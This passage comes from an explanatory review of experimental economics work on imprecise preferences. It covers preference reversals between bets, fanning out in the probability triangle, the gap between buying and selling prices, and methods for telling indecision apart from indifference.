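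The flip counts against the idea that people simply overvalue long shots, because they would then value the $-bet more highly on both scales. But it doesn't rule out the construction reading, because people may give extra weight to whatever the question asks them to state, a tendency known as scale compatibility. They would then favour the bet with the larger prize when asked about money and the bet with the better odds when asked about probability. Imprecision and scale compatibility both predict the flip, so the stronger evidence for imprecision has to come from the intervals.

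*Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk* (Butler, Isoni and Loomes, 2012) reports that the intervals were wider for the $-bet in money and wider for the P-bet in probability, as MacCrimmon and Smith's argument requires. Cubitt and colleagues calculate that every interval covered between 21% and 28% of the undominated range. In money, that is roughly A$17 to A$22 for the $-bet and A$5 to A$7 for the P-bet. In probability, it is roughly 5 to 7 percentage points for the $-bet and 15 to 20 for the P-bet.

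Butler and Loomes also report that, when valuing the $-bet in money, people typically became unsure between 15% and 20% of the way up the range of sums, and sure again just over 40% of the way up. For the P-bet, they became unsure between a third and a half of the way up, and sure again at 60% to 80%. If the sums ran from nothing to each bet's prize, a typical interval of uncertainty was about A$14 to A$33 for the $-bet and A$10 to A$17 for the P-bet. Someone who chose a sum at random from each interval would price the P-bet higher only about 3% of the time, which fits the near absence of opposite reversals.

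But these typical intervals overlap by only about A$3, so the imbalance is due more to where the intervals lay than to how wide they were. The $-bet's interval may have been high because dominance left so much room above it, or because the A$80 prize drew people's attention upward. The top of the P-bet's interval also depended on whether the sums rose or fell during the sequence. The point at which people became sure was therefore somewhat sensitive to the procedure, although under the imprecision reading sure answers should be stable.

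### Does the flip survive when answers affect payment?

The participants had no financial reason to report their doubts accurately, so the intervals may be unreliable. But they also made paid choices between each bet and either five fixed sums or five fixed chances of A$160. People abandoned the $-bet more gradually than the P-bet as the sure sum rose, and the P-bet more gradually than the $-bet as the chance of A$160 rose. We would expect a gradual change if people were unsure over a wide range, but it could also occur because different people switch at different points.

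Butler and colleagues followed this up with 138 students at the University of East Anglia, who made every choice at least three times. The $-bet was a 25% chance of £40, and the P-bet was a 90% chance of £10 for some students and a 65% chance of £10 for the others. The alternatives to both kinds of bet were sure sums from £4 to £10 and 10% to 25% chances of winning £60. Choices involving the P-bets were less noisy than those involving the $-bet when the alternative was a sure sum, and noisier when it was a chance of £60.

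This result supports Loomes and colleagues' conclusion that noise around a fixed value for each bet is a poor model of such experiments. But it does not show that dominance is the cause, because people whose attitude to risk varies, as in the earlier example of the two moods, would produce the same pattern.

Collins and James provide less favourable evidence. In one part of their experiment, 60 people started with a bet and stated the lowest chance of winning $80 they would accept in exchange for it. The computer then drew a chance at random, and the exchange went ahead only if that chance was higher than the one they had stated, so they had a reason to answer honestly. In each of the five pairs of bets, the P-bet had a 70% chance of winning and the $-bet a 25% chance. The prizes ranged from $2 for the P-bet and $30 for the $-bet in one pair to $42 and $70 in another.

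Since the odds never changed, the undominated ranges were the same for all five pairs, so MacCrimmon and Smith's argument predicts more opposite than standard reversals in each. This happened only for the pair with the largest prizes, which produced 21 opposite reversals and 4 standard ones. The other four pairs together produced 27 opposite and 43 standard reversals. When people stated selling prices instead, for five pairs with varying odds, standard reversals outnumbered opposite ones by 135 to 8. The predominance of standard reversals is very robust when people state prices, but the shift to mostly opposite reversals seems to depend on the size of the prizes, which the simple version of the mechanism does not explain.

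### The probability triangle

The same reasoning may explain other departures from expected utility theory. In 2011, Butler and Loomes applied it to a second set of questions that the same 89 people had answered in the same sessions.

Economists often draw lotteries with three possible prizes as points in a right-angled triangle. Suppose the prizes are $40, $20 and nothing. The height of a point is the chance of $40, its distance from the left edge is the chance of nothing, and the remaining probability is the chance of $20. The top corner is a sure $40, the bottom-left corner is a sure $20, and the bottom-right corner is nothing for certain. Lotteries on the sloping side pay either $40 or nothing.

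A line connecting lotteries that someone finds equally good slopes upward to the right, because she needs a better chance of $40 to make up for a greater chance of nothing. If the slope is 2, she needs two more percentage points of chance of $40 for each extra point of chance of nothing. With these prizes, the slope is 1 for someone who cares only about average payoffs. A steeper line means greater risk aversion.

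Under expected utility theory, all of a person's lines are straight and have the same slope. In experiments, people's choices usually imply lines that are steeper towards the upper left of the triangle and flatter towards the bottom right, a pattern economists call fanning out. A person whose lines fan out is cautious when a good prize is likely but more willing to gamble when she will probably get nothing.

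Butler and Loomes use two lotteries to show how imprecision could produce this pattern. The better one is an 80% chance of $40. A person looks for an equally good lottery on the left edge, where every lottery pays either $40 or $20. She is sure that a 60% chance of $40 on that edge would be better and a 10% chance would be worse. If she settles on the middle of that interval, 35%, the line between that lottery and the 80% one has a slope of (0.80 − 0.35) ÷ 0.20 = 2.25.

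The worse lottery is a 20% chance of $40. She looks for its match along the bottom edge, where every lottery pays either $20 or nothing. She is sure that an 80% chance of $20 is better and a 30% chance is worse, and she settles on 55%. The chance of nothing is 80% in the original lottery and 45% in its match, so the slope is 0.20 ÷ (0.80 − 0.45), or about 0.57. She appears cautious in one case and fond of risk in the other, although she picked the middle of her interval both times.

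The intervals are again illustrative, but the ranges of undominated answers explain why they might lie where they do. Butler and Loomes measure these ranges along the two edges of the triangle. For the 80% chance of $40, four-fifths of the undominated answers are worth less on average than the lottery, so they look cautious. For the 20% chance, four-fifths are worth more on average, so they look risk-seeking. If people can answer from anywhere in their intervals, the slopes range from 1 to 3.5 for the better lottery and from 0.33 to 2 for the worse one. A person would therefore sometimes show the reverse pattern, but less often.

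In the experiment, 45 participants answered questions with a top prize of $40 and 44 answered questions with a top prize of $60. Each made 20 paid choices as well as the graded comparisons. In the $40 group, only 11 people chose an 80% chance of $40 over a lottery with a 30% chance of $40 and a 70% chance of $20, but 36 chose a 20% chance of $40 over a 28% chance of $20. The line between the two options has a slope of 2.5 in both cases, so a person who follows expected utility theory should take the riskier option in both or in neither. Across both groups, 45 of the 89 participants fitted strict fanning out, two fitted strict fanning in, where the indifference lines get steeper towards the bottom right, and 42 fitted neither.

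The graded comparisons gave similar results. With the $40 prize, the average slope fell from 3.25 for the 80% chance to 0.68 for the 20% chance. With the $60 prize, it fell from 2.89 to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected of someone who considers only average payoffs.

These data also help to show whether the width of an interval depends on the size of the undominated range or on how similar the options are. Butler and Loomes compared lotteries with an 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% chance of the top prize, all of which had undominated ranges of the same length. The 60% lottery was between 75% and 100% further from its equivalent in the triangle than the 20% lottery was, so it was less similar to the options it was matched with. Yet the intervals for all four lotteries covered 21% to 23% of the undominated range with the $40 prize, and 25% to 27% with the $60 prize. The width depended on the undominated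 range and the size of the top prize, but not on how far apart the options were in the triangle.

The intervals also occupied nearly the same part of the undominated range for each of the four lotteries. This fits MacCrimmon and Smith's idea, but it would also occur if people changed their answer after roughly the same number of steps in every lottery. Butler and Loomes reply that the same participants changed their answers at quite different points when they valued the P-bet and the $-bet. Fanning out also appeared in the paid choices, which did not follow a sequence. Changing answers after a similar number of steps therefore cannot explain all of the results, though it may have made the intervals' positions look more regular than people's preferences are.

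Another violation concerns mixtures of lotteries. With the $60 prize, 21 of 44 people preferred a 60% chance of $60 to a 90% chance of $20. The experimenters also offered a mixture equivalent to a one-third chance of playing the first lottery and a two-thirds chance of playing the second, which gives a 20% chance of $60, a 60% chance of $20 and a 20% chance of nothing. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers the 90% chance of $20 to the 60% chance of $60 should also prefer it to the mixture. But 32 people chose the mixture over the 90% chance of $20. The undominated range is again skewed in the direction of the violation, because three-quarters of the answers it allows for the mixture are better than a 90% chance of $20.

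Some theories in which people distort probabilities can also produce these patterns in the triangle. Butler and Loomes prefer imprecision because those theories cannot explain preference reversals and because imprecision seems a simpler account of how people think. Their evidence is about where intervals lie and how choices vary between lotteries. Cubitt and colleagues found little sign that the people with the widest intervals commit the most violations (see the previous section).

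### Vague probabilities

Imprecision could also produce reversals without involving the undominated range. Bayrak and Hey, in *Expected Utility Theory with Imprecise Probability Perception Explaining Preference Reversals*, suggest that people are vague about the odds rather than about what a bet is worth to them. They cite a 1988 experiment by Budescu and colleagues in which people bid almost the same amounts for lotteries whether the odds appeared as numbers, diagrams or words. In Bayrak and Hey's model, which they have also presented as Preference Cloud Theory, a person treats a stated probability *p* as a range from *p* − β to *p* + β. One simple formula for the margin is β = ψ*p*(1 − *p*), where ψ is larger for people less familiar with probabilities. The margin is zero when an outcome is certain or impossible and largest when its probability is 50%.

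The person then combines the two ends of the range according to how pessimistic she is. A complete pessimist uses only the end that is worse for her, a complete optimist uses only the better end, and most people are somewhere in between. The worse end is a low chance of winning when she chooses a bet, but a high chance of winning when she sells one, because she may be giving up a prize.

Bayrak and Hey's main example uses two bets with the same average payoff. With the prizes multiplied by ten, one bet offers an 80% chance of £12.50 and the other a 20% chance of £50. If ψ is 0.5, the margin is eight percentage points for both. The results below are for a complete pessimist who values money at face value.

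| | P-bet: 80% chance of £12.50 | $-bet: 20% chance of £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of chances she has in mind | 72% to 88% | 12% to 28% |
| Value when choosing | £9 | £6 |
| Selling price | £11 | £14 |

She chooses the P-bet and asks more for the $-bet. A complete optimist would choose the $-bet and ask more for the P-bet, because the last two rows would change places. In this example, any leaning towards pessimism produces the standard reversal, and any leaning towards optimism produces the opposite one. If extra money matters less to people the more they win, moderately pessimistic people can be consistent, and only stronger pessimism produces a standard reversal.

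This model explains why a person might reverse every time without any randomness in her answers. It also predicts that pessimists will ask more for a bet as sellers than they would pay as buyers. But it fits the 2007 results poorly. The participants' certainty equivalents came from choices between bets and sure sums, not from selling prices. Under the model's rule for choices, a pessimist should rank the two bets the same way whether she compares each with sure sums or chooses between them directly, yet there were 134 standard reversals. Bayrak and Hey do not apply the model to probability equivalents, and it is not obvious how pessimism alone could make the same people reverse in one direction when they value bets in money and in the other when they value them in probabilities.

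### Unresolved values

The philosopher Isaac Levi traced reversals to a person's unresolved conflicts. In his theory of choice, someone may be undecided between several ways of ranking her options. An option is admissible if it is best on at least one ranking she still takes seriously. When several options are admissible, she can use a secondary consideration, such as safety, to choose among them.

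Suppose one person holds the two moods from the previous section at the same time, as two standards for valuing bets. The 25% chance of €84 is worth more by average payoff, and the 80% chance of €22 is worth more by the cautious standard. She has not decided which standard is right, so both bets are admissible, and she takes the second because it is safer. If she will sell a bet only for a sum high enough by both standards, she asks for the average payoffs, €21 for the first bet and €17.60 for the second. She has then chosen the second bet but priced the first higher, which is a standard reversal.

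The same rule can produce the flip. If she exchanges a bet only for a chance of €120 that is high enough by both standards, she asks for 20.9% for the first bet and 34.3% for the second, which agrees with her choice of the safer bet. Someone who settled the choice by taking the larger prize would instead be consistent when valuing the bets in money and make the opposite reversal when valuing them in probability. Neither person's answers involve randomness or depend on the limits set by dominance. However, the result depends on assuming that people hold out for an amount that satisfies both standards, which goes beyond the general idea of unresolved values.

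The philosopher Erik Angner accepts that a person who follows Levi's theory can reverse her preferences, but he argues that the available evidence appears to disconfirm Levi's specific account of the experiments. A different tie-breaking rule might fit the evidence better, but it would need support from something other than the reversals themselves, because with enough freedom to choose the rule, the theory could accommodate a reversal in either direction.

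## How much of the preference reversal phenomenon does imprecision explain?

Imprecision alone probably explains only a minority of the reversals between bets. In the best test, Loomes and Pogrebna had the same people choose repeatedly between bets and sums of money and also state what each bet was worth. When the sum was £11, people usually took it over the $-bet, yet on average they said the bet was worth more than £18.

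### Inferring a value from choices

Loomes and Pogrebna treat the sum of money that a person would choose over a bet half the time as the bet's value to her. There is usually such a sum even when her choices vary and she has no single sum at which she switches from the bet to the money.

Asking each question only once can make imprecise preferences look circular. Suppose there is a sum of money that someone would choose over each bet half the time, but her choices vary more when the $-bet is involved. When the money is slightly above that sum, she takes the $-bet over the money 27% of the time and the P-bet over the money 7% of the time. Between the two bets, she picks each half the time. If 100 people like her made each of the three choices once, about 12 or 13 would prefer the $-bet to the money, the money to the P-bet and the P-bet to the $-bet. Only two or three would have the opposite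 three preferences. An experimenter might conclude that many people have circular preferences, when the imbalance comes entirely from the wider variation in choices about the $-bet.

In their first experiment, Loomes and Pogrebna had people choose between each bet and nine sums of money, from £4 to £12, and repeated each choice four times. They estimated a person's value for the bet as £3.50 plus 25p for each time she chose it. Someone who always chooses the bet over £7 or less, and never over £8 or more, chooses it 16 times, so her estimated value is £7.50. Someone who wavers between £6 and £10 may also choose it 16 times, which gives the same estimate. The estimate therefore shows where a person's choices are centred, regardless of how much they vary.

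Participants also chose directly between the two bets eight times. A person counts as reversing if she usually picks the P-bet but her other choices imply a higher value for the $-bet. Random variation should mostly cancel out over so many choices, so a large number of reversals would suggest that people's typical preferences are cyclical.

### What people chose and what they stated

The first experiment had 101 participants. The $-bet was a 30% chance of £40 and the P-bet a 70% chance of £15. Only ten people reversed, nine of them in the standard direction, and the values they placed on the two bets never differed by more than £1.50.

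In the second experiment, which had 184 participants, the $-bet was a 25% chance of £50 and the P-bet was an 80% chance of £12. This time people also stated values, four times for each bet. They moved a slider, which always started at zero, until they were satisfied that they would rather play the bet than take a sum such as £7.50, but would rather take 10p more than play. The payment rule gave them a reason to answer honestly, and Loomes and Pogrebna never described the task as buying or selling. They scattered these questions among the choices to make it easy for people to be consistent.

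The values inferred from choices produced 13 reversals, 12 of them standard. The median stated values of the same 184 people produced 117 standard reversals and one opposite reversal. In 85 cases, a person valued the $-bet above £12 but chose the P-bet all eight times, even though the P-bet never pays more than £12.

Participants in the second experiment also stated values for three other bets, which different groups had faced as choices.

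| Bet | Average payoff | Mean value from choices | Mean stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of £50 | £12.50 | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| 30% chance of £40 | £12.00 | £7.22 | £15.74 |
| 80% chance of £12 | £9.60 | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| 70% chance of £15 | £10.50 | £8.64 | £9.76 |
| 80% chance of £40 | £32.00 | £25.12 | £29.02 |

Stated values were higher for every bet. They were 8% to 16% higher for the three bets with good odds, and more than twice as high for the two long shots. People appeared very cautious about the long shots when choosing, but fond of risk when stating a value.

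These results make it unlikely that circular preferences are the main cause, because reversals mostly disappeared when the values came from choices. Careless pricing is harder to rule out than unbiased error, because its effects need not cancel out over repeated answers. In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga considers a person who prefers a 97% chance of £8 to a 31% chance of £32 but names prices at random between zero and each bet's prize. She will price the $-bet higher 87.5% of the time, and averaging repeated answers will not remove the bias, since her prices will centre on half of each prize. But random prices for a bet with a £50 prize would have a standard deviation of about £14, while the four values that each person stated for the $-bet had an average standard deviation of £4.32. People were therefore not picking at random from the whole undominated range.

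Braga also develops a model in which a person has several sets of preferences and draws one at random for each decision. The model can reproduce the lopsided pattern of reversals, but only if people's preferences are distributed in ways he finds hard to justify.

### Could the range of doubt be that wide?

Imprecision can explain the difference between a person's two values for a bet only if that difference fits inside her imprecision interval. For the $-bet, the difference averaged £11.77, and 173 of the 184 participants stated a value above the one their choices implied. The share of participants choosing the $-bet fell from 71% when the alternative was £4 to 15% when it was £11. Someone who always takes £11 over the bet but values the bet at £18 has stated a value well outside the range over which her choices vary.

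However, variation in choices is not the same as doubt, and Loomes and Pogrebna did not ask people how sure they were. Butler and Loomes did ask in their 2007 experiment, where the $-bet also had a 25% chance of winning. Scaled to a £50 prize, their typical interval starts between £7.50 and £10 and ends a little above £20. The average stated value of £18.32 falls inside that interval, and the average value from choices falls slightly below it. A defender of imprecision could therefore argue that people resolve their doubts near the bottom of the interval when they choose and near the top when they state a value.

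The direct choices between the bets make this defence less convincing. A sure £12 is better than the P-bet, so someone who is unsure whether the $-bet is worth more than £12 cannot consistently be sure she prefers the P-bet. The 85 people who valued the $-bet above £12 should therefore have been unsure which bet they preferred, yet they chose the P-bet all eight times. If they had been choosing at random, only one in 256 would have done that.

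The 85 may have had a strong leaning toward the P-bet rather than a settled preference for it. Someone who picks the P-bet 90% of the time has a 43% chance of picking it eight times in a row, and people may habitually play safe when they are unsure. But nothing in the students' 1971 ratings suggested that reversals come from doubtful choices. It is more plausible that many of the 85 had a settled preference for the P-bet, and that stating a value led them to contradict it.

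Imprecision can more easily explain the other 32 standard reversals, about a quarter of the total. That figure is only a rough guide, because some people among the 85 may have been unsure but consistently cautious, and some among the 32 may have had no doubts.

### Does each procedure have its own range?

Another possible reply is that people have one range of acceptable values when they choose and a different one when they state a value. There is some evidence for this, since people's stated values were fairly consistent with each other but only weakly related to the values their choices implied. People who stated high values for one $-bet also did so for the other, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two values put everyone in the same order). In the second experiment, the rank correlation between stated values and values from choices was only 0.17 for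 the $-bet and 0.31 for the P-bet. The difference between a person's stated values for the two bets was unrelated to the difference between the values implied by their choices.

But separate ranges would undermine the idea of a stable core. Suppose someone's choices imply that the $-bet is worth between £5 and £8, while her stated values vary between £16 and £20. If we ask her to choose between the bet and £12, she takes the money without hesitation. If we ask her to value the bet, she is equally confident that it is worth more than £12. Only her comparisons with sums below £5 or above £20 are stable, and those in between depend on the procedure. This is very close to the construction reading, with some uncertainty added to each constructed answer.

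The reply can still be tested if it specifies how the two ranges are related, as Johnson and Busemeyer's 2005 model does. In this model, a person asked to value a bet starts from some sum, compares it with the bet, and moves up or down until she can no longer tell which she prefers. If she starts at half the prize, she works down from £25 for the $-bet and up from £6 for the P-bet. She therefore tends to stop near the top of her range for the $-bet and near the bottom for the P-bet.

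This predicts that people will undervalue the P-bet, but they did not. Starting from the full prize would fix this, since people would then work down to both values. However, the model also implies that people whose choices reveal a high value for a bet should state a high value for it, and Loomes and Pogrebna regard the correlations as too weak to support this. Without such a link, researchers can test the reply only by measuring the range of doubt separately under each procedure.

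### Reversals between earlier and later payments

Similar reversals occur when people compare payments at different times. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, asked about £1,600 in 18 months and £2,500 in five years. Many people choose the earlier payment but say the later one is worth more cash today.

The experiment used the same method as the one with bets. Participants chose between each payment and each of 11 immediate sums, from £400 to £1,400, and made every choice four times. They also stated the value of each payment four times. The money was imaginary because the researchers could not pay such large sums years later. Of the 122 participants, 102 gave answers that allowed a full comparison.

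Stated values produced 47 standard reversals and one opposite reversal. Values inferred from choices produced 38 standard reversals and two opposite ones. When Li and Loomes ignored differences of £25 or less, to allow for imprecision, the choice-based reversals fell to 29 standard and one opposite, while the number based on stated values did not change. Inferring values from choices had removed about 90% of the standard reversals between bets, but here it removed only about a fifth.

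Many of these people therefore seem to have circular preferences between the two payments and cash. This contradicts the 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, which attributed only about 15% of reversals involving payments at different times to circular preferences. Li and Loomes attribute the difference to the earlier study's method, which classified only 104 of its 296 reversals and could miss circular preferences when people overvalued both payments.

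They give the example of a person who prefers the earlier of two payments, although her choices between each payment and cash imply that she values the earlier one at £875 and the later one at £925. When asked to state values, she gives £1,150 for the earlier payment and £1,250 for the later one. The 1990 method used a reversal only if a preset cash sum fell between the two stated values. With £1,200, she takes the cash over either payment, so under this method her reversal counts as merely overvaluing the later payment. With £900, which is outside that range, she would have preferred the later payment to the cash, the cash to the earlier payment, and the earlier payment to the later one.

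Imprecision may still contribute. In the direct choices between the payments, 57% of answers were only "probably". People who are unsure about all three comparisons can choose in a cycle without contradicting anything they are sure of. But this does not explain why nearly all the cycles run in the same direction, so something in the comparisons must also be biasing the answers.

The stated values are better evidence for imprecision. The group totals looked as if nearly everyone who "probably" preferred the cash when choosing had switched to preferring the future payment when stating a value, while most of those who "definitely" preferred the cash still did. We would expect this if the procedure mainly changed answers that people were unsure about. But group totals do not show that each person stayed within her own range.

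It may also be wrong to treat choices as the correct answers and stated values as inflated. The average values from choices imply that people require a return of 49% a year to wait for the earlier payment and 23% a year to wait for the later one. The stated values imply 18% and 11%, which are closer to ordinary returns on investment. Li and Loomes therefore leave open whether people overvalue the payments when they state a value or undervalue them when they choose. Loomes and Pogrebna also take no position on which procedure reveals a person's true preference between bets.

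### The gap between buying and selling values

People also tend to ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so their willingness to accept exceeds their willingness to pay. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Imprecision could explain the gap instead, if unsure buyers cautiously quote the bottom of their range and unsure sellers the top.

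*On the interpretation of the WTP/WTA gap as imprecise utility* (Giraud, 2010) builds a formal theory in which the gap is the range of imprecision. A person strictly prefers one object to another only if she would pay more for the first than she would accept for the second. If she would pay up to £10 for a lamp and accept no less than £15 for it, she prefers it to a mug for which she would accept £8. The theory shows that this interpretation is coherent, but testing whether imprecision causes the gap requires a separate measure of the range.

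The road-injury study described earlier, *Imprecise Preferences and the WTP-WTA Disparity*, had such a measure. Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1994) found considerable imprecision but concluded that it could explain only part of the gap between what people would pay and what they would accept. The least that people would accept for an increase in risk was often more than the most they would pay for an equivalent reduction. If a person's buying and selling ranges do not overlap, she cannot have drawn both answers from the same range. Morrison (1998) also found a gap that remained after allowing for imprecision.

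Bayrak and Kriström reached a more favourable result, with the gap disappearing when people could answer with a range instead of a single price. The trading rule may explain part of this, because only the top of a buyer's range and the bottom of a seller's range affected whether they traded. Comparing those two ends would shrink the gap even if nobody's view of the good had changed. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate gap.

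In their lottery ticket results, people who did not yet know whether they would buy or sell gave ranges that were, on average, about three-quarters as wide as the gap between the single prices that buyers and sellers had to name. This suggests how much of the gap imprecision might explain, but the groups were so small that the true proportion could be quite different.

Lewandowski, Woźny and Jakubczyk (2026), in *Loss aversion or preference imprecision?*, propose a way to separate the two explanations. A person issues a ticket and promises to pay the prize if it wins, instead of selling a ticket she already owns. This removes any effect of ownership. In one numerical example, a ticket pays 10 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and the person thinks the event has exactly a 50% chance of happening.

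| Price of the ticket | Would she buy it? | Would she issue it? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.39 | Sure she would | Sure she would not |
| 2.39 to 4.05 | Not sure | Sure she would not |
| 4.05 to 5.95 | Sure she would not | Sure she would not |
| 5.95 to 7.61 | Sure she would not | Not sure |
| Above 7.61 | Sure she would not | Sure she would |

The gap between the highest price at which she is sure to buy and the lowest at which she is sure to issue is 5.22. In the middle row she confidently refuses both sides of the bet. Imprecision cannot explain this, so Lewandowski and colleagues attribute that part of the gap to loss aversion. The two rows containing "not sure" cover 3.32, or 64% of the gap. But both rows may reflect the same doubt about what the ticket is worth. If we count that doubt only once, imprecision accounts for 1.66, or 32%. Without further assumptions about the person's preferences,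 the method therefore gives only a lower and an upper limit for imprecision's share.

In a companion experiment, Lewandowski and colleagues used this method with 92 students in Poland, who considered imaginary tickets paying, for example, either 600 or 100 zlotys. The results varied greatly between people: imprecision explained the whole gap for some, none of it for others, and for a third group both explanations played a part. A fourth group had prices at which they were not sure of refusing either side of the bet, the opposite of what loss aversion predicts.

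The students who were surest about refusing both sides also tended to have larger gaps. Lewandowski and colleagues contrast this with a 2023 study by Chapman and co-authors, which found at most a weak link between the gap and loss aversion. However, Lewandowski and colleagues measured loss aversion as one component of the gap, so some correlation between the two was likely. Chapman's result counts against loss aversion as the main explanation, but it does not show that imprecision explains the gap instead, because other forms of caution could also lead people to set low buying prices and high selling prices.

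## How can an unsure preference be told apart from indifference?

Someone who would take either of two options may find them exactly equal, or she may be unable to tell which she prefers. A single choice can't distinguish these cases, because she could pick either option in both. Making one option slightly better is more informative, because someone who was indifferent will now prefer it, while someone who was unsure will often remain unsure. Experimenters have also let people skip a question, postpone a choice, pick several options or leave the decision to chance. Depending on the method, between about a fifth and three-quarters of participants behave as if they were unsure, but each of these behaviours can have other causes.

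### The small-improvement test

Suppose someone cannot decide between a sure £36 and a 50% chance of £100, and we raise the sure sum to £37. She certainly prefers £37 to £36, so if she had been indifferent between £36 and the lottery, she would now prefer £37 to the lottery. If she still cannot decide, she was not indifferent.

The test can rule out indifference but not confirm it. If the extra £1 does decide her choice, she may have been indifferent, or £36 may have been at the very top of her imprecision interval.

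Cubitt and colleagues' response table contains a series of these tests. Their imaginary respondent was unsure in seven rows, each offering 50p more than the row before. She could have been indifferent in at most one of them. Any unsure interval of two or more rows therefore involves more than indifference, provided the respondent meant what she marked.

### Differences too small to notice

A small improvement might also change nothing because the person can't detect it. The psychologist Duncan Luce illustrated this in 1956 with 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one lump of sugar, the last contains five, and each cup contains a hundredth of a lump more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but someone who dislikes sweet coffee clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

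Luce called preferences of this kind a semiorder. Each option has one exact value, and the person prefers A to B only if A's value is higher by more than some threshold. She could fail to respond to an extra £1 because it is below her threshold, even though her values are settled.

The width of the interval helps distinguish this case from imprecision. Suppose her threshold is *t* pounds and a lottery is worth £25 to her. She will be undecided about sums from £25 − *t* to £25 + *t*, a range of 2*t*. But if she prefers £24.50 to £24, her threshold is less than 50p, so that range should be less than £1. The respondent in the table was unsure over a range of £3, which is wider than such a threshold would produce.

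A defender of thresholds can reply that people find it harder to notice a difference between a lottery and a sum of money than between two sums of money. That is plausible, but it makes the threshold depend on which things a person is comparing. Calling the threshold a limit on perception then no longer explains much, because "threshold" has become another name for the range over which the person is unsure.

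### More than one utility function

Economists can represent an unsure person by giving her a set of utility functions instead of one. The idea goes back to a 1962 paper by Robert Aumann, who dropped the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarize it in a single condition. If *U* is the person's set of utility functions, then

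A is at least as good as B if and only if E[*u*(A)] ≥ E[*u*(B)] for every *u* in *U*,

where E[*u*(A)] is the average utility of A's prizes, weighted by their probabilities. She prefers A if every function ranks it higher. If some functions rank A higher and others rank B higher, the two are incomparable. With only one function in the set, this is ordinary expected utility theory.

Two functions are enough to pass the small-improvement test. Suppose one of a person's functions is the face value of money and the other is its square root, as in the earlier example of the two moods.

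| Option | Face value | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of £100 | 50 | 5 |
| Sure £36 | 36 | 6 |
| Sure £37 | 37 | 6.08 |

The face-value function ranks the lottery above £36, and the square-root function ranks it below, so she cannot compare the two. Both functions rank £37 above £36, so she prefers £37 to £36. But they still disagree about £37 and the lottery, so she cannot compare those either, despite the extra £1. The functions disagree for every sum between £25 and £50. She is sure that she prefers the lottery to any sum below £25 and any sum above £50 to the lottery. The set of functions therefore produces an imprecision interval with stable preferences on either side.

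Her preferences are also transitive, because if every function ranks A above B and B above C, every function ranks A above C. Indifference requires every function to rate two options exactly equal, which rarely happens when the functions differ. Under this theory, we should therefore expect more incomparability than indifference.

Doubt about facts can have the same effect as doubt about values. In an example from Nielsen and Rigotti, someone cannot choose between two insurance policies. She may not know how much she minds risk, or how likely she is to fall ill. Truman Bewley's theory represents the second case with one utility function and a set of probabilities. She prefers one policy to the other only if it is better under every probability in the set.

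### Reading indecision from choices

A set of utility functions does not determine what someone will do when the functions disagree. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, show that choices can still distinguish an unsure preference from indifference if we relax a standard rule of consistency. Under that rule, a person who finds two options equally acceptable on one menu must accept both or neither on any other menu that contains them.

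In one natural theory of this kind, a person accepts any option that no other available option beats. If she can have the lottery or £36, she accepts either. If we add £37 to the menu, she rejects £36 but still accepts the lottery, because £37 beats only £36. Someone who found the lottery and £36 exactly equal would have rejected both. Adding a third option can therefore make an unsure person reject one of two options while still accepting the other, which never happens when she is indifferent between them.

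This is the small-improvement test again, using choices instead of statements. To apply it, an observer needs to know every option the person would accept, but most experiments record only the one she chooses.

### People who say they do not know

The simplest approach is to let people say that they cannot rank two options. Nielsen and Rigotti did this online with over 1,300 participants, 639 of them in the main experiment. Participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Participants compared this gamble, and another that paid $9 or $11, with a list of 25 gambles. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same or say that they did not know.

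Nielsen and Rigotti gave people a reason to be honest by using their answers to choose a gamble for them, instead of paying them for the gambles they had ranked. A computer program estimated each person's preferences from her answers, leaving out any "don't know" answers, and chose a gamble based on that estimate. Someone who guessed when she was unsure therefore risked distorting the estimate. One participant in ten received the chosen gamble as payment, on top of a fixed $5.

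In the main experiment, 252 people (39%) said at least once that they did not know. They gave this answer in an average of 3.3 of their 50 comparisons, and it made up about 3% of all participants' answers. "Exactly the same" was more common, at 4.5%, although the theory predicts the opposite. Some people may have chosen "exactly the same" when they were unsure.

Most participants seem to have understood the difference, however. When a gamble appeared alongside itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said that they did not know. If we plot each gamble as a point, with its two payoffs as the coordinates, gambles that people ranked the same as the $14/$2 gamble were on average $5.96 away from it, while those they could not rank were $9.20 away. This fits the idea that a person has several utility functions, whose rankings can differ more when one gamble pays much more in one event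 and much less in the other. A fixed threshold of perception would not explain why doubt increases with distance.

People also took longest to answer "don't know", averaging 10.5 seconds, compared with 9.7 for "exactly the same" and 8.8 for a definite ranking. The difference from definite rankings was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.076), but it is some evidence against the idea that people said "don't know" to save effort, since they should then have answered quickly.

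Effort may have mattered more in a later version with 200 new participants, in which Nielsen and Rigotti replaced some payoffs with formulas containing unknown amounts, such as 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1). About half of the participants could not rank these gambles, and 76% said "don't know" at least once during the session. Nielsen and Rigotti rightly take this as a sign that people are willing to admit doubt when they have it, but some participants may have answered "don't know" to avoid doing the algebra.

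Doubt in the main experiment seems to have been mostly about values rather than verbs. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% said "don't know" at least once, but so did 36% of those who were sure. Among new participants who learned the exact probability, 37% did.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, point out two weaknesses of this method. The payment rule does not guarantee that answering honestly is in a participant's best interest, especially as participants knew little about how the program worked. Participants also could not teach the program to toss a coin, so someone who actively preferred a coin toss to either gamble may have answered "don't know" instead.

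### Does forcing a choice cause contradictions?

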